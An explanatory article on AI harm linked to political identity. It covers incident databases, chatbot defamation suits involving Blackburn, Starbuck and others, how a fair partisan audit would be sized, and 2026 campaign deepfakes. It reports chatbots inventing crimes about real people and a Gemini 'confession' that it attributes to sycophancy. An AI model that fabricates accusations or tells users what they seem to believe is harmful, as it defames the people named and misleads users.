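# AI harm on the basis of political identity: recorded incidents and the dispute over political bias in deployed systems

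## What it means for AI to harm people over their politics

AI harm on the basis of political identity is harm that an artificial intelligence system causes, or helps someone to cause, because of a person's party, ideology or political opinions. It usually includes chatbots that falsely accuse politicians of crimes, fabricated footage of candidates, automated moderation that removes political posts, software that helps governments find dissenters, and chatbots whose answers favor one political side. Complaints come from the right and the left, and from many countries. The events are often easy to document, but it is much harder to show that politics was the reason for them, and people often skip that step in public arguments.

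Political identity includes the views other people infer as well as those a person declares. A man can lose his job because a system wrongly marks him as an opposition supporter, even if he has never voted.

### Three different complaints

Some people harmed by AI merely happen to be political. Chatbots have produced false accusations against the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, but they also make up crimes about people with no public politics. Politicians are well known, users ask about them often, and errors about them reach the news. A false accusation against a senator does real harm, but it is little evidence either way about whether the senator's party was a factor.

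A person is harmed because of their politics when the harm would not have happened if they had belonged to the other party and everything else had stayed the same. Sometimes a human being acts on the person's politics, such as a campaign worker who orders a deepfake (AI-made footage of a real person doing or saying what they did not) of a rival candidate in the 2026 elections. Software can also treat people differently because of their politics, even if nobody intended it, as when a filter has learned to treat one party's slogans as abuse. Such unequal handling is usually called differential treatment.

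Slant is a measurable lean in a system's outputs towards one political side, whatever its cause, and it can exist without an identifiable victim. *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers Yale-led research on historical summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The summaries had unintended political leanings and shifted readers' opinions. The entry lists the affected party as "general public". A small shift across millions of readers may well matter more than one libel, but showing that it happened requires measuring many readers.

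"Political bias" means slant or unequal treatment that someone considers unfair. The term has no definite meaning until that person names a standard of fairness.

### Language models and classifiers

A language model is a program that continues or answers text, and it is the core of every modern chatbot. Developers first train it on enormous quantities of writing. The program predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The trained program can plausibly continue almost any text. In fine-tuning, people then write example answers or rate competing ones, and further training makes the program more likely to produce the kind of answers they prefer.

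The company then deploys the model as a product, adding a system prompt (standing instructions that users usually do not see) and often web search and safety filters. A political lean can enter at any of these stages, and an outsider who sees only the finished answer cannot tell which. Because the model generates likely text, a false statement (a "hallucination") has the same confident tone as a correct one.

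A classifier assigns a label or a score to an item, such as a post, a link or a job application. If it assigns a score, the operator picks a threshold, and items that score above it trigger an action such as removal, a warning or a rejection. Lowering the threshold catches more rule-breaking but also raises the false positive rate, the share of acceptable items that the classifier wrongly flags.

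The OECD's incident monitor uses a series of AI models to classify news events, and its published procedure has no step in which a person confirms the facts. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. The models then label each event's articles individually, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and harm type from three articles, and checks whether the event duplicates an earlier one.

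### Who records incidents, and what they ask

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the best-known human-edited archive, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the editorial rules. Editors look for a specific event, harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and a causal role for the AI system, which they judge by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. They do not rule on whether the allegation is true. Each record has fields for the system, its developer, its deployer and the harmed parties, but no field for why these parties and not others came to harm.

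That question comes from a classification scheme that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built for the database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm by four elements: an entity, an actual or potential harm to it, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, which includes differential treatment over a protected characteristic. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm, the category that covers most political harm.

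One CSET field records the basis on which harm was potentially uneven. The field definitions, in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, list ideology as a protected characteristic, along with race, religion, disability and veteran status. Annotators seldom selected ideology. The official tally, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, has 43 incidents under race, 21 under sex, 11 under religion and 2 under ideology. Of these, 37 of the race incidents and both ideology incidents also meet CSET's definition of AI harm. An earlier edition of the taxonomy, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, displays its five most common bases, from race with 23 incidents to age with 5, and ideology is not among them.

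The chart with the two ideology incidents is undated and does not identify them. It cannot reflect many recent incidents, though. According to a later note in the repository that CSET (2023) opened for the taxonomy, annotation ran from June 2022 to June 2024, covered nearly 300 incidents, and has stopped.

Language models have since taken over much of the sorting. Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that assigns risk categories and severity ratings to incidents across the whole database. The project now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each one on 13 types of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The tool's developers report that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. They also warn that rating incidents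 one at a time misses diffuse harms that build up across many events. Political slant is one of these diffuse harms.

### One incident, field by field

In March 2026 the OECD's monitor logged a case in which OpenAI's ChatGPT had flagged links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, as potentially unsafe but had not flagged similar links to ActBlue, the Democratic one. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. These facts come from the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). The case is simple enough to code by hand. CSET had stopped annotating long before, so the entries below apply its definitions as an illustration.

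| CSET question | Entry | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI system involved? | Maybe | ChatGPT is an AI system, but a link warning can come from a plain blocklist |
| Clear link to the outcome? | Yes | Without the warnings there is no unequal treatment |
| Tangible harm? | None documented | Lost donations are plausible, but the OECD's summary mentions none |
| Identifiable harmed party? | Yes | WinRed |
| Harmed group? | Yes | Republican campaigns and donors who use WinRed |
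| Basis of potentially uneven harm? | Ideology | Only one party's links drew the warning |
| Different treatment because of a protected characteristic? | Unsure | OpenAI's account and the suspicion of bias conflict |
| Built or deployed to do this harm? | No evidence | OpenAI describes a malfunction |

The incident is coded "ideology" in the basis field and "unsure" in the differential-treatment field. These entries are compatible because the first field concerns who was harmed and the second concerns why. Under CSET's instructions, annotators may enter "yes" for differential treatment only when there is clear evidence of discrimination, and must enter "unsure" when accounts conflict. Settling the question would require knowing which rule or signal triggered the warnings, and whether it would also have flagged ActBlue links with the same technical features.

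The OECD's machine-filled fields are less useful here because they list the affected stakeholders as "consumers" and "general public" and the harm as "reputational" and "public interest", so nobody could find the case by filtering for harm to Republicans. But the machine-written rationale describes the case as direct harm with "potential election interference", which goes well beyond what the summary supports.

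### Why the counts mislead in both directions

Two of the nearly 300 incidents, less than one per cent, involved ideology. That figure is not a reliable estimate of the true share of AI harm that is based on politics.

The database depends on what reaches the public, mostly through the press. Hoffmann and Frase found in 2023 that English-language articles made up more than 99 per cent of its reports. Atherton and McGregor expect it to under-represent harm inside private organisations and harm done through routine administration, and they list press freedom as one influence on coverage. A government that uses AI to pick out its critics is unlikely to announce it, and local newspapers may be unable to report it. Deepfakes, by contrast, do their damage in public. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's overview of the dataset, making deepfake video is the most common purpose of the AI systems involved.

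Motive is also hard to establish. An applicant whom a screening tool rejects over an old campaign post will probably never learn the reason, and even the developer may be unable to reconstruct it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that causation is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which is sometimes impossible to determine. CSET sensibly requires clear evidence, but this excludes unproved cases from the "yes" count even if politics was the reason for the harm. Coders have also hand-coded fewer than a fifth of the 1,600 incidents, so they have not answered the ideology question for most of the archive.

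Editorial rules also affect how many incidents are counted. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI Incident Database chose to index harms to society even where no individual victim was apparent. Under the 2026 guide, aggregate studies that identify no specific event belong in a separate category, "issues", and political AI content is not an incident merely because it is misleading or offensive. An older record, *Twitter Recommender System Amplified Right-Leaning Tweets*, covers Twitter's own finding that its home timeline amplified right-wing politicians and news organisations more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries. The database classifies this as an incident and lists left-leaning politicians, news organisations and users as harmed parties. Under the current rules, an editor might well file the same study as an issue.

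Raw counts can also be too high, because an accusation can be enough for an entry. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that Google's chatbot flagged several Republican senators, and no Democrats, for hate speech. That is worth investigating, but establishing bias would require comparing the statements themselves and asking the chatbot the same question about both parties.

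One system can also account for several entries. The feed algorithm of X, formerly Twitter, is an example. The OECD's *X's AI Algorithm Amplifies Right-Wing Political Content to Uninterested Users* (2024) draws on newspaper investigations, while its *X's Algorithm Shifts Users Toward Conservative Political Views, Study Finds* (2026) covers an experiment with nearly 5,000 US users. Both deserve a record as separate pieces of evidence, but they are not two separate harms in the ordinary sense. Late coverage also creates duplicates. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a new event.

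Growth in recorded incidents over time needs the same caution. In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of recorded AI incidents keeps rising while their share of all AI-related news events stays stable. A monitor that draws on news reports records more incidents when there is more news about AI. None of these archives counts the times people used the systems without harm, so none can yield a rate. Though good for finding cases, they are a poor basis for deciding which party or country has suffered more.

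### Political identity in law

CSET chose to treat ideology as a protected characteristic, but American law mostly does not. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not politics. A private employer whose software screens out Democrats or Republicans does not violate Title VII for that reason alone, although it might if the screen worked as a proxy for race or religion. Government employees have more protection, because the First Amendment limits the government as an employer and federal civil service law forbids discrimination over political affiliation.

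Some states fill part of the gap. California bars employers from controlling or directing their employees' political activities or affiliations, and New York protects certain political activities outside working hours. The District of Columbia goes further and includes political affiliation in its human rights law. Whether an automated rejection is lawful can therefore depend on where it happens.

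In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts political opinions in a special category of data, along with health, religion and ethnic origin, and prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and information that people have manifestly made public themselves. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. The case concerned sexual orientation, but the reasoning extends naturally to software that guesses a person's politics from what they read or who their friends are.

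These rules cover some of the three complaints better than others. Defamation law can help a politician whom a chatbot falsely accuses, and the politician does not have to show that politics was the motive. Employment and data protection law can cover some harm done because of a person's politics, depending on where that person lives. Neither Title VII nor Article 9 applies to a chatbot whose answers favor one political side if it handles nobody's personal data.

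## False accusations by chatbots against political figures

### How a model invents a crime

Gemma is a family of fairly small language models that Google releases for developers to build on. In October 2025 someone asked it, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Nobody has accused Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, of rape. Blackburn (2025), a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describes the response. Gemma answered that a state trooper alleged during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate that she had pressed him for prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. She ran in 1998, the trooper does not exist, and the links in the answer led to error pages and unrelated articles.

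Outsiders have not traced the computation behind that answer, but researchers understand the general mechanism. In training, a model forms strong associations for facts that appear in many documents and weak ones for facts that appear in few. Blackburn is well known, but there is much less text about her early campaigns. Journalists also do not write articles reporting that nobody has accused a senator of rape, so the model has almost no text from which to learn that the answer is "no".

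The wording of the question also affects the answer. A politician's name next to "accused of rape" resembles the opening of a news story, and in most real news stories of that kind the accusation exists. A chatbot generates likely text, so "During her 1987 campaign" is a plausible start to its answer. The model then continues from those words, most likely with a scandal that includes a place and an accuser. Some questions presuppose even more. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the conservative activist Starbuck (2025) reports that when a user asked Gemma how many victims Starbuck had, it gave a figure of at least eight women. He says that no woman has ever accused him.

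A model can invent links to nonexistent pages in the same way, because web addresses follow a regular pattern: a newspaper's domain, perhaps a date, and a few words from a headline. Starbuck lists invented articles from Rolling Stone, the Daily Beast and the Wall Street Journal. Google's AI also named Joe Rogan, Glenn Beck and Fox News's Jesse Watters among the broadcasters who had covered the allegations. It was apparently using famous media names in general, including ones friendly to conservatives.

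The details of Gemma's accusations against Starbuck changed between answers. On 14 August 2025 it named two accusers in response to one query and a third in response to another, none of whom exists. One answer mentioned no legal cases, while another described Starbuck suing his accusers. This variation fits better with the model writing a new story each time than with a fixed smear stored in the system. A made-up Rolling Stone article did recur, possibly because later questions mentioned it.

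Web search helps, but it does not prevent every false accusation. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) covers a lawsuit over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Author James Keene alleges that the summaries described him as serving a life sentence, citing a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim, and later as the murderer of three women. Keene once went undercover in a prison to inform on a suspected serial killer, so the system may well have confused the two men. ChatGPT made a similar mistake in 2023 about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. It described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually helped to expose it.

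### Blackburn's complaint to Google

Blackburn learned of Gemma's answer just after a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025. At the hearing, she had raised other false claims generated by Gemma, that Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that Blackburn had publicly defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, replied that hallucinations are a known issue and that the company was working hard to reduce them. In a letter the next day, Blackburn asked how Gemma had produced the answer about her, what Google does about political bias in training and safety review, why its filters failed, and how it would prevent a repeat.

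Google responded publicly that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and did not intend it for factual questions (quoted in Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*). Google withdrew the model from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Developers could still use it through a programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

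In a second letter on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) rejected Google's written reply. By her account, the company called hallucinations unavoidable in all language models and considered the withdrawal a sufficient remedy. She objected that developers had already put copies of Gemma into hundreds of applications. She is right on this point, because taking down a website does not affect copies on other people's computers.

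She also reported that Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not fabricate anything when it received the same question. This is good evidence that Google could have released a safer Gemma, but it does little to show that Google wanted to smear her, because a company with that aim would probably not have left its most widely used model out.

In her first letter, Blackburn nevertheless claimed that Google's systems disproportionately target conservatives with false or disparaging content, "whether intentional or the result of ideologically biased training data". She accused Google of "a long history of targeting, censoring, and smearing conservatives" in a statement of 3 November, *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). The letters describe fabrications about two people, herself and Starbuck, and give no results for any Democrat. She gives no rates of such content for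 conservatives or for others, which she would need to show that the targeting is disproportionate.

### Starbuck's suit against Meta

Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta six months before he sued Google. According to Starbuck (2025, *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc*), the dispute began in August 2024, when an X user replied to him with a screenshot from the Meta AI chatbot. The chatbot had said he was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and had linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. He was in Tennessee that day. When he questioned the chatbot himself, it also said he had been arrested and called him a white nationalist.

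His lawyer wrote to Meta the same day. Meta's outside counsel replied that an investigation was under way, but a reply from a Facebook support address said that Meta did not understand how it could be responsible and suggested that he contact whoever had posted the content, although Meta's own model had generated it.

Meta later stopped the chatbot from using his name in written answers, but this filter did not change the underlying model. In April 2025 the voice version was still claiming that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct, and it suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights.

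Starbuck's suit against Meta sought more than $5 million, Fortune reported. The parties settled in August 2025, shortly after a presidential order on political neutrality in AI bought by the federal government. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucinations, and that Meta declined to discuss any payment. No court ruled on whether Meta had defamed him. The joint statement refers to reducing "ideological and political bias", but Starbuck had warned in his complaint that Meta's conduct could harm any American consumer, regardless of political affiliation.

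### Starbuck v. Google

The complaint against Google, filed in Delaware on 22 October 2025, is more openly political. It begins with Bard, Google's chatbot in 2023, which produced arguments for executing Starbuck and falsely tied him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. PPC Land reported that the claim was for $15 million and quoted a Google spokesman as saying that the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations the company had addressed in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also presents the Bard answers as those for which Google might be liable.

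But the 22 statements for which Starbuck seeks damages all date from 14 August to 17 October 2025, after Google had replaced Bard. They include accusations of the rape of a minor, presence at the Capitol riot and a shooting over a parking space. Fifteen of them date from 14 to 21 August, which suggests that somebody was questioning the models intensively. That person's identity matters in law because a false statement is not defamation if only its victim has seen it.

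Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to induce hallucinations and had failed to name anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck's lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss in full on 24 July 2026. A judge rules on such a motion before either side has to produce evidence, assuming that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asking whether the plaintiff could win on them. Delaware courts ask whether success is possible, while federal courts require something closer to plausibility. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer (2026) describe Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive.

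To prove publication, Starbuck has to show that the statements reached someone else. Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed them. He alleged that his children and colleagues received the statements. He also described two strangers, a woman whose mothers' group had read about assault accusations in a biography generated by Google's AI, and a man who believed, from the same kind of source, that Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot. He also relied on a chatbot answer that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Adams found this sufficient for now but warned that proving who received the statements may be difficult.

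Both sides accepted, for this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure. He must therefore prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. American courts call this "actual malice", although it has little to do with ill will. Because Google is a company, he will have to prove that the particular people responsible for publication had this knowledge or recklessness.

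His most promising evidence is probably two letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters, but thought it possible that they identified the same falsehoods and that the responsible staff read them and did nothing. The later stages of the case still pose a difficulty, because a company warned about one invented crime learns that its model is unreliable about this man, but not that the model will next invent a parking-lot shooting. How much a company must do with that general knowledge is unsettled.

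**Damages.** Google argued that Tennessee law applies and does not presume that defamation causes damage. Adams replied that emotional distress is enough in Tennessee, and that Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family and a history of death threats. The complaint survived under either state's law, so Adams did not decide which one applied.

Google relied heavily on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely said that Mark Walters, a conservative radio host, embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Adams distinguished the case mainly because the Georgia court ruled after the parties had exchanged evidence. That evidence showed that users saw warnings about accuracy and that a reasonable reader in the recipient's position would not have believed the claim. In the Delaware case, the wording and placement of Google's warnings are not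 yet in evidence. Walters had also produced no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false, while Starbuck says he warned Google in advance.

The ruling allows Starbuck to demand documents and question witnesses. It does not decide whether his allegations are true, whether anyone outside his circle read the 22 statements, or whether Google's warnings protect the company. Google conceded for the purposes of the motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, so the ruling does not decide that question either. No later ruling or appeal was known as of early December 2026.

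Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, already looks like a weak defence. It protects online services from liability for what other people post on them, but Volokh and Bambauer argue that it does not cover text that a company's own AI generates.

### The chatbot's "confession"

On 9 September 2025, Gemini's response to a user's prompt attributed its falsehoods to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google executives disagree with politically, with Starbuck as a prime example. A later response gave Google's main motive as silencing a critic of its censorship policies. Starbuck treats these responses as admissions.

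Adams considered it possible that the chatbot could examine its own design, knew that Google had engineered it to defame people such as Starbuck, and reported this accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be", she wrote, she would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. She did not endorse the theory, but applied the rule that a judge must draw inferences in the plaintiff's favour at this stage.

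The confession is very weak evidence about Google. A language model produces text about itself in the same way as text about anyone else, and it cannot discover an executive's intentions by inspecting its own weights. It could have counted the users who received a falsehood only if Google had connected it to the relevant logs, so the precision of its figure, 2,843,917, does not make the figure more reliable. Models also tend to fit their answers to what the user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy. A long conversation about lies and political enemies is therefore likely to lead to a confession to a political plot.

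Starbuck's complaint gives good reason to doubt chatbot answers about Google's conduct. In 2023 Bard generated a statement that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to him, which Starbuck says Google did not do. He rejects that answer but relies on another chatbot answer about Google's conduct, although nothing beyond the answers themselves distinguishes the two.

Discovery could settle much of this and offer a rare chance to examine a developer's motive through its internal records. Usage logs would show who received which statements, the full conversation would show what came before the confession, and training records would show whether anyone at Google gave the model instructions about Starbuck or other conservatives.

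### Is there evidence of partisan targeting?

The complaint includes one direct comparison between left and right. Bard supplied arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to argue that "AOC should be put to death for offending people", referring to Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The contrast deserves a follow-up, but one pair of prompts cannot separate politics from at least three other explanations. Bard had already falsely described Starbuck as an extremist, and its arguments drew on that description. Ocasio-Cortez is far more famous and holds office, so safety training may well have covered threats against her more thoroughly. A chatbot can also refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next.

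Blackburn, Starbuck and Walters are all conservatives. One would expect such cases if chatbots targeted conservatives, but also if chatbots falsely accused everybody at the same rate and conservatives were more inclined to look for such errors, publicise them or sue. The cases are also not independent, since Blackburn learned of the fabrication about her right after publicly raising Starbuck's case. If chatbots falsely accused members of both parties at the same rate, and the first two cases to become famous were a random draw, both would involve Republicans about a quarter of the time.

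The mechanism does not depend on American party politics. Keene's lawsuit concerns a supposed murder conviction and has no evident political element. In Germany, Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the Munich court held Google directly liable because the summaries were its own content. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called Poland's centrist prime minister, Donald Tusk, a traitor, though those outputs seem to have had a different cause.

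None of this disproves Blackburn's charge. A model could invent crimes about people of any party and still do so twice as often for Republicans. This might happen, for instance, if it learned from news text in which accusations appear more often beside Republican names. That would be a real partisan difference even if nobody intended it. Finding it would require asking the same questions about many politicians from both parties.

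### What a fair audit would need

An audit would estimate a false-accusation rate for each party. This is the share of questions about politicians with no such accusation on record to which the model responds by inventing one. Suppose the rate is 2 per cent for Democrats and 4 per cent for Republicans. The usual standard is a test that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists (its power) and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap where none exists (its significance level). The number of independent cases needed per party is then approximately:

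n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in the middle measure how much each rate varies by chance. The square of the gap is in the denominator, so detecting a smaller gap requires a larger sample.

| Rates compared | Independent cases per party |
|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | about 135 |
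| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | about 3,820 |

A modest study would probably detect a chatbot that made frequent false accusations mostly against one party. It would not detect a difference between a 2 per cent rate for one party and 4 per cent for the other, although that difference would matter to the politicians accused. At those rates, even with 1,140 cases per party, auditors would expect only about 23 false accusations against one party and 46 against the other.

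The need for independent answers makes the task harder. An auditor who asks about Blackburn a thousand times learns a lot about how a chatbot treats her but very little about how it treats Republicans in general. The equivalent number of independent answers is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per politician and *ρ* is the correlation between answers about the same person. With 100 politicians per party, 20 questions about each and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 answers per party are equivalent to only about 300 independent ones.

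With the same correlation, the test would need at least 342 politicians per party even if auditors asked an unlimited number of questions about each one. Congress has only 535 voting members, so auditors would have to include state legislators, who are also useful because there is less reliable text about most of them.

The politicians should be comparable in office, sex, amount of press coverage and history of genuine scandal. Each question needs a new conversation so that one false claim does not lead to another. The questions should include both neutral ones ("Who is this person?") and loaded ones. Raters should check the answers against court and news records without seeing the politician's name or party, so someone else has to look up the records first. Refusals need a separate count because if a model declined to discuss Democrats but answered freely about Republicans, its refusals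 would create a gap in false accusations.

Matching never removes every difference between real people, so a second test should use invented politicians. The auditor makes up several hundred names and asks about each one twice, once as a Republican state senator and once as a Democratic one, keeping every other word the same. The model has no text about any of them, so if it consistently invents more crimes under one label, the label is the cause. The result would not show whether anyone at the company intended the difference. Showing that would require internal records like those Starbuck can now request from Google.

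## Fabricated video, images and audio aimed at candidates and parties

Someone chooses the target of a campaign deepfake, so there is seldom much doubt that the motive was political. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, published a deepfake of James Talarico in March 2026 because he was a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. It is much harder to establish how much damage the deepfake did, and to whom.

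### From a candidate's posts to a fake on screen

The raw material for these fabrications is public, so Talarico could not stop anyone from copying it. Years earlier, he had written on social media that radicalised white men were the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and like any candidate he had hours of recorded speech online.

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description and, if the picture is of a particular person, by reference photographs. A voice-cloning system extracts the characteristics of a voice from a recording and applies them to any script. The company behind a tool can block requests to depict real politicians, but a campaign can switch to another tool or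 run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. An advertising executive told the Washington Times that a television spot used to cost $10,000 to $15,000 to produce and can now cost as little as $50 (Gerbo, 2026).

In the NRSC's ad, a computer-generated Talarico recites his real posts to the camera. The ad also gives him invented remarks, such as "So true", according to The Express Tribune (2026). A viewer who looked up the posts would find them and might reasonably conclude that the whole video was real.

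Broadcasters and social networks can also stop fakes. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor a candidate's own ads, but they may refuse ads from outside groups, and social networks may refuse both. In June the conservative non-profit Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads about Talarico, including one that showed him in a dress, singing about "changing the gender of all your offspring". The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) put the cost of the campaign at six figures. Tuquero's *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that most of the ads were still on X on 22 June and that the ads had been displayed about 1.4 million times on Facebook.

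The sponsor normally decides on the label, within any state rules. The NRSC put "AI-generated" in small type in a lower corner. Platforms and readers can sometimes detect a fake by a hidden watermark. When Texas governor Greg Abbott posted an image of what looked like a female Talarico, a check with Google's Gemini indicated that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of it. Such checks generally work only when the AI tool's maker adds a watermark.

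After that, the only remedy left is rebuttal, which is slow. One of the June ads showed Talarico rolling out a welcome mat at the border for armed men. He had said that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". Correcting the ad means repeating the damaging half of the quotation and then explaining the rest. Talarico also told an interviewer that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors, which contradicts the song.

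Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election. The NRSC's ad appeared almost eight months before polling day and the Citizens for Sanity series almost five, so neither release fell within the ban.

### What the 2026 counts measure

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, published its first count of AI-made ads in May 2026. The figures below come from two of its 2026 publications, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*. The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

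| Count in 2026 | Ads | Spending | Republican or pro-Republican sponsors | Democratic or pro-Democratic sponsors | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The Wesleyan project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. The latest total for 2026 is $187 million, with 90 per cent of the ads from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck credits Poynter, a journalism institute, and does not name the researchers behind the total, but describes it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That ratio is consistent with Wesleyan's 2024 figure, so the 2026 total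 probably comes from the same project.

To find ads, the project follows reports from the press and AdImpact (the firm that supplies its spending estimates), searches for ads with an AI disclaimer, and checks footage that its coders flag as suspicious. All three methods miss many ads. Most of the ads found by October had no disclaimer, and a coder is unlikely to notice an AI-made handshake that replaces a stock clip. In 2024, researchers at New York University searched the political ads in Meta's and Google's public archives by hand because the data they could export didn't include the AI labels. They found 71 examples of AI use in that year's elections, according to *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

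The totals therefore undercount AI-made ads, but they could overcount the people who have been falsely depicted. They include harmless uses, and perhaps ads like one from New York's Republican candidate for governor in which the Tooth Fairy complains about the cost of living.

The search method could also distort the party split. Reporters and coders notice outrageous deepfakes, so a party that mocked its opponents with fakes would show up in the count more than one that used AI for scenery. The disclaimer search over-represents sponsors who obey labelling rules. In May, Wesleyan's coders had just started, so the count relied mostly on press reports and disclaimers, and nearly half of the ads had labels. By September the coders had contributed more and the labelled share had dropped to 31 per cent. Some of that drop may be due to the change in method rather than to sponsors disclosing less.

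Still, a distorted search is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The October percentages imply about 178 Republican ads and 26 Democratic ones, so the true numbers would be equal only if the project had missed about 150 more Democratic ads than Republican ones. Overall spending does not explain the gap either. The Republican side accounted for about 58 per cent of the two parties' spending in Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), but for 88 per cent of the spending on AI ads. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Democrats, with few exceptions, were not using AI in ads. In a survey of political consultants that Greenwood cites, more Republicans than Democrats used AI daily.

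Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, offered an explanation for the imbalance in an interview for *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). He said Republican campaigns risk less with their own voters by using AI because Republican leaders have praised it. The imbalance is therefore probably real, though nobody knows its exact size. But it is an imbalance among sponsors, and Republicans have also paid for fakes of other Republicans, so the table does not show how many of the targets were Democrats.

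### American cases: who was harmed

The fakes of Talarico harmed him by attributing beliefs to him that he does not hold. Another fake, an ad from his rival Ken Paxton's campaign, showed Talarico scrawling in a Bible with a crayon and saying that God was "non-binary". The fakes also harmed any voters who mistook these beliefs for his platform. Talarico won the seat, but a false portrayal seen by millions of people can hurt even a candidate who wins.

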